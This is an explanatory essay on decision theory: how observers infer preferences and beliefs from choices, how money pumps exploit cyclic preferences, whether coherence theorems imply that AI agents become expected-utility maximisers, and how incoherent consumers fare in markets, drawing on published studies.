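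A mistake about discounting can reverse the inferred order of someone's preferences. If a person takes 10 now over 15 in two days, an observer who ignores discounting concludes that the person prefers the 10 itself to the 15. An observer who assumes value = amount / (1 + delay in days) concludes only that the person values the later prize at less than three times the earlier one. More choices like this make the first observer more confident in the wrong answer, and after 300 she is almost certain of it.

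Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached a similar conclusion for a much wider class of problems in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They studied the three planners that researchers most often assume, one perfectly rational and two partly random. An observer who assumes the noisy planner from the lunch example can be wrong about the noise level and still infer what the agent wants, but a wrong discount rate can lead to a wrong inference with any of the three. An observer who isn't sure how someone discounts should therefore keep several possibilities open, as Evans and colleagues do, rather than pick one and collect more data.

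### Forecasting without knowing what the agent wants

For many purposes the observer can leave the question open, because all the pairs that fit a policy predict the same behaviour. A shopkeeper deciding how many cigarettes to stock doesn't need to know whether his customer wishes he could quit.

But a real observer knows the policy only in the situations she has seen, and pairs that agree about those can disagree about others. Suppose that Alice walks past a closer doughnut shop on her way to the one she always visits. She may prefer the farther shop's doughnuts, or she may not know that the closer one is open. Both explanations predict that she will do the same tomorrow. If someone tells her that the closer shop is open, she should keep walking in the first case and stop there in the second. Her past visits can't show which she will do.

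Incentives raise the same problem. If the price of cigarettes doubles, a man who enjoys smoking may cut down a little, while one who wants to stop may take the chance to quit. The indifferent planner, with its reward of zero, gives no forecast until someone specifies what the policy does at the new price.

Researchers have nevertheless built good predictive models of human choice without assuming coherent preferences. Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. With enough data, the most accurate network took both gambles as input together and didn't have to assign each a separate value, so it could represent the context effects that a single utility function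 excludes.

Tobias Thomas and colleagues found in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024) that the online participants were unusually close to choosing at random, even when one gamble was clearly better. A model trained on their choices may therefore reflect inattention as well as attitudes to risk. Predicting the share of people who choose a gamble also gives little evidence about whether any individual has a preference cycle.

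Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), is much broader. They fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

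Critics of Centaur doubt that it would cope with larger changes. Wei Liu and Nai Ding gave it misleading instructions for some of the tasks, and in some cases it still predicted the answers people had given under the original instructions. A person given the new instructions would probably have answered differently. The tests were few, but an observer most needs to know what people are trying to do when predicting how they will respond to changes of this kind.

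Accurate forecasts can also mislead someone who has the power to change behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an advertiser that manipulates people into buying a product and then concludes from the purchases that they like it. The advertiser could predict the sales perfectly by assuming either that people are rational and want the product whenever they see the advertisement, or that they never wanted it and the advertisement overrode their judgement. The accuracy of its forecasts therefore doesn't justify its conclusion that people like the product.

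### Measuring beliefs with simple bets

An observer who can't tell what an agent wants may still be able to find out what it believes. The price an agent puts on a single bet is a poor guide to its beliefs, as it was for Bob, the cautious bettor from Neth's paper on risk attitudes. But Bob is indifferent between winning a dollar if a coin lands heads and winning a dollar if it lands tails. His caution affects both bets equally, so the observer can infer from his indifference that he gives heads a probability of 1/2.

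In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth (2023) builds a general method from such comparisons. Every bet has the same two prizes, one of which the agent prefers, and the observer changes only the event that wins the preferred prize. If Ann would rather win a dollar on rain than on snow, she thinks rain is more likely.

To measure Ann's probability for rain, the observer needs a lottery whose tickets she considers equally likely to win. Suppose there are ten tickets, and Ann would rather bet on rain than on any three of them, but would rather bet on any four than on rain. Her probability for rain is then between 0.3 and 0.4. With 100 tickets, the observer can narrow it to within 0.01. In general, if k is the largest number of tickets out of n that Ann considers no more likely than rain, her probability is the limit of k/n as n grows.

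Neth proves that this gives one consistent set of probabilities if Ann's simple bets meet a few conditions:

- She prefers some prize to another, and changing the two prizes doesn't change which event she would rather bet on.
- She can compare any two bets with the same prizes, and these comparisons are transitive.
- She never prefers a bet to getting its better prize for certain, or getting its worse prize for certain to the bet.
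- If she prefers a bet on X to a bet on Y, she still does when the same further event also wins the better prize in both, and the reverse holds too. The further event must not overlap with X or Y.
- She can divide up events as finely as the measurement requires.

Ann can meet these conditions and still have cyclic preferences over other options. The academic with the three contracts could meet them all, and so could someone who makes the Allais choices or picks the worse of Birnbaum's two gambles. Ann may even be unable to compare most of her options.

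The method fails for some people. Someone who enjoys gambling may prefer a chance of a prize to the prize itself. Others avoid unknown odds, as in Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, so no probabilities fit their choices. The need for finely divided events is a smaller problem in practice, since an observer who only needs to know whether Ann's probability is above or below 0.3 can stop at ten tickets.

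The results can be useful even if Ann's other choices are incoherent. Suppose an urn contains red, yellow and black balls, and she would rather win a dollar on red than on black. Someone then offers her two bets that both pay two dollars on yellow, but one also pays a dollar on red and the other a dollar on black. An adviser can tell her that, by her own beliefs, the bet that includes red is better. Ann may need this advice, because the conditions don't guarantee that she would see this herself.

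The method also has an advantage over inferring rewards, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the measured beliefs unchanged. Imagine an agent that wants apples more than pears but always does what it wants least. It picks pears over apples, so the observer wrongly infers that it wants pears more. When it bets, it makes apples as unlikely as possible by putting the pears on the event it considers more likely, so the observer still correctly infers which event that is.

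## What a money pump needs in order to work

An agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing until something moves it round the cycle, which a money pump does with a series of trades. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, whose example was the academic with the three contracts. Philosophers have used the pump to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, and some AI researchers have used it to predict that advanced AI won't have them. Both arguments depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses, as well as on the cycle itself.

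### Three trades with the dean

The academic prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate one (B), B to the assistant one (C), and C to A. In Gustafsson's version of the story, he already has an offer of A, and the dean takes $20 for each exchange:

1. The dean offers C in place of A, and the academic hands over $20 and takes it.
2. The dean offers B in place of C, and the academic hands over another $20.
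3. The dean offers A in place of B, and the academic hands over another $20.

He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. For this to work, five things must be true of the academic:

- He accepts any swap for something he prefers.
- He looks only one step ahead.
- He ignores what he has already held and given up.
- He would rather keep his $20, but the fee never changes which contract he prefers.
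- Contract A is the same thing to him at the end as at the start.

Some agents with an apparent cycle fail the first condition. The committee that needs unanimity, for example, will turn down the dean's first offer.

The fee has to be small enough for the agent to accept. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get it, so the dean can always find such a fee. This assumption is plausible for real preferences, but less so for habits, such as always picking the first option on a list.

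The academic also has to keep valuing money the same way as he gets poorer. Earlier fees make no difference to any single trade, because he has lost them whichever contract he takes. But after 100 laps he would have paid $6,000, more than a full professor's salary. He would probably care more about an extra $500 by then, and his preferences might no longer form a cycle.

The last condition fails for someone like Maurice, who doesn't want to look like a coward. Suppose a travel agent sells him a mountaineering trip, exchanges it for a trip to Rome, and then offers to let him stay at home. He may refuse, because staying at home would now mean he had backed out of mountaineering.

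### How foresight stops the standard pump

Suppose that the dean announces all three offers in advance and that a refusal ends the deal. The academic can now use backward induction, working out his last choice first and using that prediction to make the earlier ones.

- At the third offer, he would choose between A with $60 less and B with $40 less. He would take A.
- At the second offer, accepting B would therefore lead to A with $60 less, while refusing would leave him with C and $20 less. He would keep C.
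- At the first offer, accepting would therefore lead to C with $20 less, while refusing would leave him with A. He accepts.

He trades once and stops. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to the one he had, which is an ordinary purchase.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, explains why this always works against the standard pump. The agent can keep what it has by refusing the first offer, so if it correctly predicts where the trades will lead, it will start trading only if it prefers that result to what it has. The academic doesn't prefer A with $60 less to A, so he will never complete the cycle.

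To escape the money pump, the academic has to predict what he will actually do later, or be able to keep to a plan. Without either, he could survey the possible results, decide that B would be acceptable and plan to stop there. But when he gets to B, the dean offers him A, and he accepts because he prefers A to B.

### An exploiter who keeps coming back

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works even against an agent who uses backward induction. The dean makes one change, which is that a refusal no longer ends the deal. If the academic refuses an offer, the dean repeats it in the next round, and if he accepts, the dean moves on to the next contract in the cycle. With three rounds, the decision tree looks like this:

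```
Round 1     Round 2     Round 3     He ends with

accept ───┬ accept ───┬ accept      A, $60 poorer
          │           └ refuse      B, $40 poorer
          └ refuse ───┬ accept      B, $40 poorer
                      └ refuse      C, $20 poorer
refuse ───┬ accept ───┬ accept      B, $40 poorer
          │           └ refuse      C, $20 poorer
          └ refuse ───┬ accept      C, $20 poorer
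                      └ refuse      A, nothing paid
```

In round 3 he accepts whatever the dean offers, because he always prefers it to what he has and no more offers will follow. In round 2, if he has accepted the first offer, accepting again leads to A with $60 less and refusing leads to B with $40 less, so he accepts. If he has refused the first offer, accepting leads to B with $40 less and refusing leads to C with $20 less, so he also accepts. In round 1, accepting therefore leads to A with $60 less and refusing leads to B with $40 less, so he accepts and ends up paying $60 for the contract he already had.

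He would rather have A without paying, and the bottom branch of the tree leads there. But he would have to refuse three offers, and he knows he wouldn't refuse the third. Rabinowicz proves the same thing happens with any number of rounds, as long as the fees never change the agent's preferences, so over 30 rounds the academic would pay $600. Refusing an offer only reduces the number of trades by one, which leaves the agent with something it likes less.

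This argument assumes that the academic would choose rationally even after making a mistake, which he might doubt. Backward induction tells him to accept the first offer, so he can refuse it only by making a mistake, and to work out what refusing would lead to, he has to predict what he would choose after that. The same doubt can arise about accepting. Suppose he expects that he would refuse both later offers after accepting the first. Accepting then leads to C and refusing leads to B, so he should refuse. Accepting would now be the mistake, so his odd prediction is only about what he would do after a mistake. He escapes the pump, but he ends up with B and $40 less, which he likes less than the A he started with.

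### A simpler pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by making the payment the first offer. They call their version the Upfront Money Pump. The academic starts with A, and this time accepting any offer ends the deal:

```
Offer 1: pay $20 to keep A ── accept ── A, $20 poorer
   │
 refuse
   │
Offer 2: swap A for B ─────── accept ── B
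   │
 refuse
   │
Offer 3: swap A for C ─────── accept ── C
   │
 refuse
   │
   A
```

At offer 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. So at offer 2 he would be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At offer 1 he is therefore choosing between B and paying $20 to keep A. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays $20 to keep a contract that he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

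Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the deal, so the academic never has to trust himself after a mistake. We can show this by assuming that refusing offer 1 is rational and deriving a contradiction. Under that assumption, he reaches offer 2 without having made a mistake and can still trust himself. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, he would reach offer 3 without a mistake and take C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 would not be rational, and he would take B. He can predict this at offer 1, where he prefers A with $20 less to B. Refusing offer 1 is therefore not rational, which contradicts the assumption.

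The same design can take any amount of money from an agent who always keeps the same preferences when the preferred option costs one cent more. The exploiter first offers A for $1,000,000.02. If the agent refuses, the next offers are B for a cent less, C for a cent less than that, then A again, and so on down to C for one cent. By backward induction, the agent accepts the first offer. The academic would refuse it, since his preference for A over B surely wouldn't hold if it meant losing a million dollars he doesn't have. The example mainly shows how much the result depends on the assumption about money.

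The upfront pump is also unusual in that the academic pays only if he looks ahead to the later offers and believes the dean will make them. If he looks only one step ahead, he refuses to pay $20 for nothing, refuses B because he prefers A, and then gets C for free.

### Keeping to a plan

The academic could still escape by sticking to a plan to refuse all three offers. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent picks an acceptable result from all those it could reach and follows the path to it, even if it would have preferred to leave that path had it never made the plan. Rabinowicz points out that this requires at least one of the results to be acceptable. If the academic finds A, B and C all unacceptable because he prefers something else to each of them, he has no result to plan for.

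Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to the pump. Under one, the academic refuses C at offer 3 although he still prefers it to A, which Gustafsson considers irrational. Under another, adopting the plan changes his preferences so that he no longer wants C. But if he has to give up his cyclic preferences to escape the pump, this suggests that something was wrong with them. He might instead care about keeping to his plan for its own sake. Gustafsson objects that by offer 3, the academic's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

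These objections rest on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational choice now depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach. The principle is attractive in ordinary cases. If a film is terrible, the ticket price is not a reason to stay to the end, because you have lost the money either way.

But defenders of resolute choice hold that the past can matter. A resolute agent's choices depend on plans it made earlier, so assuming separability rules out such an agent from the start. Gustafsson argues for the principle, but his argument depends on claims about what it is rational to care about, and he grants that this departs from a purely formal theory of decisions. Someone who thinks that keeping to a plan is valuable in itself has little reason to accept his argument.

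Gustafsson's argument is stronger when the agent cares only about contracts and money, because having made a plan changes neither. But before the first offer, this agent would still like to be resolute, since it would then keep A without paying $20. Whether it can be resolute depends on the agent, not on logic. Rabinowicz describes resoluteness as a form of self-control that people have to different degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones. He considers it a desirable ability, but not a requirement of rationality.

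A less demanding policy is for the academic to refuse only to pay for a contract he has already held. If he also looks ahead, this protects him completely against the standard pump. He knows he would stop at B, and he prefers A, so he never starts trading.

The policy works less well against the other two pumps. When the dean repeats his offers, the academic accepts two trades and then refuses to buy A back, so he ends up with B and $40 less. In the upfront pump he refuses to pay for A, and then takes B because he expects to take C otherwise. In both cases he would rather have gone round the loop, since he prefers A to B even after paying the fee. The policy prevents anyone from selling him what he already had, but it can leave him with a result he likes less.

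### Exploitable and irrational

The two pumps with foresight support the claim that an agent can be exploited if it uses backward induction, treats the past as irrelevant and believes the exploiter. Further premises are needed to conclude that the agent is irrational.

Gustafsson supplies two principles. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. The second is that if preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter that few people will ever face a money pump. The first principle requires that the agent pay knowingly because anyone can lose money to a person who knows more than they do. The standard pump is therefore weak evidence of irrationality, since an informed agent can escape it.

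Rabinowicz accepts that foresight doesn't protect people with cyclic preferences, but denies that this proves them irrational. He compares them to someone who expects to lose her judgement. Suppose she thinks there is a 1/5 chance that somebody will brainwash her into giving a claim H a probability of only 1/2. She now thinks that H would be 3/4 likely even then. A bookmaker can sell her two bets that she considers fair:

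- For 1, a bet that pays 5 if the brainwashing happens.
- For 15, a bet that pays 20 if H is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing doesn't happen.

If the event doesn't happen, she loses 1 on the first bet. If it does, she gains 4 on the first bet, but she now thinks the second is worth only 10 and sells it back at that price, which costs her 5, so she loses 1 either way. There is nothing wrong with her present beliefs, but small bonuses from a persistent bookmaker can get her to accept every bet even if she sees all this coming.

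Rabinowicz acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The woman in it expects her judgement to get worse, whereas the academic expects his preferences to stay the same. A married couple who own everything jointly are a closer comparison. Suppose the wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband likes z better than y. A dealer can get her to swap x for y, him to swap y for z, and her to swap z for x, collecting a fee each time. Neither has cyclic preferences or makes a choice that is irrational by their own standards. But neither controls the other's decisions, and a person can similarly lack control over what he does later.

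This is a good reply to the claim that every certain loss reveals a fault in someone's preferences. It doesn't show that the academic's preferences are reasonable, because the dealer needs two people with different tastes, while the dean needs only one person. In their joint work, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left open whether the upfront pump shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

### No theorem says that agents become coherent

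Some AI researchers have argued that advanced AI will come to have coherent preferences. They cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximises expected utility is liable to lose things it values and get nothing in return.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility theory are exposed to avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem link axioms to expected utility, but neither is about losses. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than some alternative in one situation and better in none, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms to losses,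 but they rely on assumptions such as separability, so they are not theorems.

Thornley's main example is completeness. Suppose an agent can't compare an apple with an orange, and adding a penny to either one doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent may swap its apple for an orange, then pay a penny to swap the orange for an apple. It now has an apple again and one penny less. But nothing forced it to make these trades, because at each step it had no preference between the two options.

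Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the apple, an agent that follows this rule keeps the orange rather than pay a penny to get an apple back.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it looks ahead, the rule never makes it act against a preference. Suppose the agent has turned down W and can now get only X, which is worse than W, or Y, which is worse than X. The rule would exclude X because the agent turned down something better, leaving only Y. But by transitivity Y is also worse than W, so an agent that looked ahead would have seen that both remaining options were worse and taken W earlier.

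The academic can't rely on this proof, because his preferences are not transitive. By the dean's third offer in the standard pump, he has given up A and must choose between B and A with $60 less. He prefers A to both, so the rule excludes both options.

Gustafsson, again relying on separability, replies that once the agent has the orange, the fact that it could have kept the apple gives it no reason to refuse the later offer. Separability may be right about rationality, but Thornley is asking what an AI system will do. An agent can easily protect itself from money pumps without becoming coherent, by following a rule that prevents losses and never goes against its preferences. However, it could still have other reasons to complete its preferences, such as a deal between the members of a committee.

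Thornley's objection doesn't affect the upfront pump, because that pump doesn't assume completeness. But Gustafsson's arguments for the full set of axioms do assume it, so even if an agent can be shown to avoid cycles, much more is needed to show that it will maximise expected utility.

### Will losses make an agent coherent anyway?

Even without a theorem, one might expect the developers of an advanced AI system to remove a weakness that lets others take its money. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines this argument and finds two gaps. One concerns continuity, the axiom about trading off small risks. Nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate it. The closest attempt makes them pay a fixed fee, such as a penny, to avoid a risk however tiny it becomes, which is not a certain loss. Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness, and suspects that a money pump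 does work against agents that violate it when the aim is to model how an AI system behaves.

The other gap is the assumption that capable systems will avoid being exploitable. Bales notes that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet their companies survive in highly competitive markets. This is only suggestive, since he doesn't show how often boards have such preferences. In his more detailed argument, he weighs drawbacks against benefits.

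Coherent preferences have limited benefits because an agent loses nothing to a money pump unless someone operates it. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and be able to supply the goods. A coherent agent is still open to fraud, threats and people with better information, so an exploiter who finds no cycle in its preferences can try one of those methods instead.

Becoming coherent also has drawbacks. It takes effort that developers could spend on other abilities, and maximising expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world requires an impractical amount of computation. An agent with cyclic preferences that cares about the future may not even want a coherent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that ranks A above C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the original agent will regard as paying for something worse.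 Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits.

Grace argues that losses still matter. Like the program that bought the gym membership, an agent that wastes money has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. Coherent agents may also have an advantage in competition. None of this requires an exploiter. For example, a company that goes through three chief executives, each of whom reverses the last one's policies, wastes a great deal of effort.

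She also thinks that an agent that is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on about twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of purchases. If she is right, a forecaster can use what an agent wants now to guess roughly what it will want after its preferences change.

But Grace says that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. People still make the Allais choices. This brings her view closer to that of Bales, who thinks it plausible that AI systems will move towards coherence, especially in situations they often meet and where others are likely to exploit them. The pressure should be weak for a cycle of preferences over things the agent never trades.

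### Forecasting a series of trades

An observer who knows the academic's three preferences can forecast any single choice between two contracts. She can't yet forecast what he will do in a series of trades. The table shows where the three pumps leave four versions of him, all with the same preferences and all informed of the offers in advance:

| How he chooses | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront pump |
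|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | A, $60 poorer | A, $60 poorer | C |
| Looks ahead | C, $20 poorer | A, $60 poorer | A, $20 poorer |
| Looks ahead, but never pays for a contract he has already held | A | B, $40 poorer | B |
| Plans to refuse every offer, and does | A | A | A |

The upfront pump separates all four versions of the agent. The version that looks ahead accepts the first offer, the one that refuses to complete loops accepts the second, the one that looks one step ahead accepts the third, and the resolute one accepts none. An observer can therefore use the pump as a test, charging a fee of a few cents, before she relies on any longer forecast. The test works only if the agent believes that the later offers are coming. Other policies could also produce the same answers, so she should repeat the test with other goods.

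Each cycle of trades also gives the academic a reason to change, which is a problem for anyone profiting from him. After losing $60, he may drop one of his three preferences. Or he may keep all three but start looking ahead, refuse trades that complete a cycle, or stop dealing with the dean. Only dropping a preference would make him coherent, but any of these changes could end the dean's profits.

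The dean would see a refusal in each case and could conclude that the academic's preferences were no longer cyclic. To check, someone else could offer him a single free choice between each pair of contracts and promise no further offers. If he still takes A over B, B over C and C over A, his preferences are the same as before and only his way of trading has changed.

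## Markets, agendas and games with an incoherent participant

The dean in the last section made money by charging for each exchange. He can also profit from the academic's cycle without charging a fee, as long as he controls the order of the offers.

### Setting the order

The academic still prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the dean has him choose between two contracts, and then between the winner and the third. The dean can do this in three ways:

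| First choice | He picks | The dean then offers | He ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | C | C |
| B or C | B | A | A |
| C or A | C | B | B |

The contract that comes last always wins. A dean who wants to save on salaries should leave A, the full professorship, until last, because it pays $1,000 less than C.

The dean has to know that the academic's preferences form a cycle, but not which way it runs. In any cycle of three, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. The winner of the first choice has beaten one option, so it must lose to the remaining one. If the dean is wrong and the academic has an ordinary ranking, the order doesn't affect the outcome, so the dean loses nothing by trying.

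The dean needs to know more if the academic looks ahead. Suppose the academic knows that he will choose between A and B first and that C comes last. Picking A would lead to C, and picking B would leave him with B. He prefers B to C, so he picks B. To get him to take A, the dean must now offer A against C first and keep B for last, which requires knowing the direction of the cycle. Alternatively, the dean can wait to mention the third contract until the academic has made his first choice.

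Longer cycles also require more knowledge. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If she chooses between D and C, then between her choice and B, and then between that choice and A, she ends with A. But if she also prefers D to B, the order B, C, D, A leads to D.

Controlling the order of the questions gives less advantage when the participant's choices come from a mixture of orderings. The adviser, for example, picks each meeting place over the next one in her cycle two times in three. If she drew a new ranking for every question, the place introduced last would win with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9. But her ranking lasts all day, so the place introduced last wins only one time in three, whatever the order.

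### When traders compete

An exploiter has less power when it has rivals. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives the example of someone who thinks that eating an apple will save his life, so he values one at $10 million. The mistake costs him nothing, because competing sellers charge everyone the same price. But if he thinks that only one farm's apples will save him, that farm can charge him far more.

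The same thing can happen with preferences that reverse over time. Laibson's example is a consumer with 3 units of consumption on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. Her utility on each day is the logarithm of that day's consumption plus half the sum of the logarithms for later days. On day 1 she wants equal amounts on days 2 and 3. On day 2 she wants twice as much that day as on day 3, but she is naive and doesn't foresee this.

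| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A lone trader offers her the least she will accept each time, and she ends up with less on all three days. Economists call this kind of loss a Dutch book. The trader keeps about a third of a unit out of six. Competing traders undercut one another until they exchange consumption one for one between days. She still changes her mind, but the second trade reverses the first and she loses nothing.

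Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, known as a Dutch book. The result holds however wrong her beliefs about her own future behaviour are, but it requires that trading is free and that her preferences are time-separable, meaning the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on what she consumes on other days. In an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading has a cost, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. The naive consumer in the example would pay the cost twice and otherwise end up with what she started with.

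The theorem allows preferences to change from day to day, but it assumes that the consumer has a utility function on any one day. It therefore doesn't cover the academic, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment. Competition would probably help him too. A second university could offer the same exchanges for $19, and the fee should fall towards the cost of drawing up a contract. He might still go round the cycle, but most of what he paid would be wasted on drawing up contracts rather than kept by the dean as profit.

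A theorem about equilibrium also gives no protection if no equilibrium exists. Gabrieli and Ghosal showed that when preferences reverse over time, perfect foresight can be incompatible with prices that balance supply and demand. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a condition, effective consistency, that protects a consumer from Dutch books in a market without requiring time-separable preferences.

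### Losses that competition leaves in place

Avoiding a Dutch book is a low standard, because an agent can meet it and still be made worse off by trading. Suppose Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and correctly predicts her own behaviour. She knows that on day 2 she will trade away some of day 3's consumption, so she consumes more on day 1 while she can. At competitive prices she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six, so no trader has gained at her expense, but by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off without the ability to trade.

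Hidden fees can also survive competition, as Laibson and the economist Xavier Gabaix argued in 2006. Suppose that a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half the customers each run up $80 in fees they didn't expect. Competition pushes the price down to $60, where the bank breaks even. The naive customers pay $140. The others pay $60 and spend $10 worth of effort avoiding the fees, so the account costs them $70.

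Now a rival bank warns everyone about the fees and offers an account with no hidden fees for $100. A naive customer who heeds the warning does better to keep her current account and avoid the fees, because that costs only $70. The rival gains nothing by educating her, so no bank has a reason to issue the warning.

Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study buyers who ask one earlier buyer how a gamble turned out, and buy it if the answer is good. If a $10 ticket pays $15 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, it returns only $9 on average, but six in ten of these buyers will hear about a win and buy one. They show that such buyers can be exploited within a market through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. Unlike Laibson and Yariv's consumers, who may be wrong about themselves, these buyers misjudge what they are buying.

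### How much inconsistency costs shoppers

Actual money pumps are hard to find. In the forum post *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a user says they had thought about the question on and off for months without finding a clear case. In the closest anecdote from the replies, a man would buy a games console, realise he couldn't pay his rent, sell the console at a loss, and do much the same a few months later. Another reply suggests that people change their behaviour once they have lost out.

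Economists have instead estimated how much an exploiter could take. Suppose bread costs $1 and cheese $2 in one month, and the prices are swapped the next. A shopper buys two loaves and four cheeses in the first month, and four loaves and two cheeses in the second. Each month she spends $10 when the other basket would have cost $8. Her choices contradict each other because each month she turns down a cheaper basket that she chooses in the other month. Someone who bought each basket in the month it cost $8 and sold it to her in the month she paid $10 would make $4 on sales of $20, or 20%.

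In general, if she buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, the money pump index is

[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated it for 494 American households whose food purchases were on record from 1991 to 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, and 395 households contradicted themselves in at least one pair of periods. Searching for cycles of three and four periods added only one more household. The typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 on average monthly food spending of $213. It was higher for older, poorer and less educated households.

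The 6% is an average over only the contradictory pairs of periods, not the amount the households lost, and Echenique and colleagues call the exploiter a fictional character. Some of the contradictions may not be real, because the data record shelf prices, which leave out coupon discounts. When they allowed for errors as large as the typical coupon discount, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. Their test is biased towards this result, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of that size before even 5% of the indices were large enough to count against rationality.

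A shopper's inconsistency in one setting is also a poor guide to her behaviour in another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain with their choices in an experiment. Each customer divided 100 tokens between two accounts 22 times, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. The average consistency scores were almost identical, at 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, where 1 means no contradictions. But the two scores were uncorrelated across people, and three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

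Part of the explanation is that supermarket scores are noisy. The same shoppers' scores from different two-year periods correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19, so they could hardly predict much else. Still, with over a thousand people, a strong link to the experiment should have been visible. Within a second experiment, consistency in choices about risk correlated at 0.41 with consistency in sharing money with a stranger. A seller who wants to know which customers are inconsistent should therefore study them in the shop rather than in a laboratory.

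### Pricing for a predictable reversal

Gyms provide better evidence of what people actually paid. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, so each visit cost them more than $17. They could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100. On average, they could have saved about $600 of the $1,400 they paid over their whole membership.

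Members predicted 9.5 visits a month but made 4.17. At 9.5 visits, even the standard fee of $85 comes to less than $9 a visit, so the contract would have been a good deal if they had gone as often as they predicted. The monthly contract also renewed automatically until the member cancelled, and memberships ended on average more than two full months after the last visit. People on the monthly contract were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed to a year, although they paid extra for the right to leave.

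Someone who knows she is lazy might choose a flat fee deliberately, so that no single visit costs her anything. This could explain the high price per visit, but not the wrong predictions or the late cancellations. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency. They acknowledge that pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the results.

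Competition had not removed monthly contracts with automatic renewal, which 87 of 97 clubs surveyed around Boston offered. The clubs may still have competed away any unusual profits by lowering their fees, as the banks do in Laibson's model.

The most profitable prices depend on the kind of preference reversal. *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods* (Triviza, 2024) finds that the most profitable contract for buyers who don't foresee their own habits is a "bargain then rip-off", in which they pay a fixed fee, then buy the first units below cost and later ones above it.

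### Equilibrium without a ranking

So far the incoherent agent has responded to offers, but in a game its best action also depends on what the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, in which no player prefers another of its available actions, given what the others are doing. An agent with cyclic preferences can sometimes meet this condition, because the definition doesn't require a player to be able to rank all its actions.

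An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't settle on any of them if they are its only options, because it always prefers one of the others. If it can also choose lotteries over them, and its strength of preference v is 1 for each step of the cycle, it can settle on an equal chance of all three. When the agent compares this lottery with A for certain, the chance of B counts against the lottery and the chance of C counts equally in its favour, so the agent is indifferent. The same is true against B and C, and therefore against every lottery over the three.

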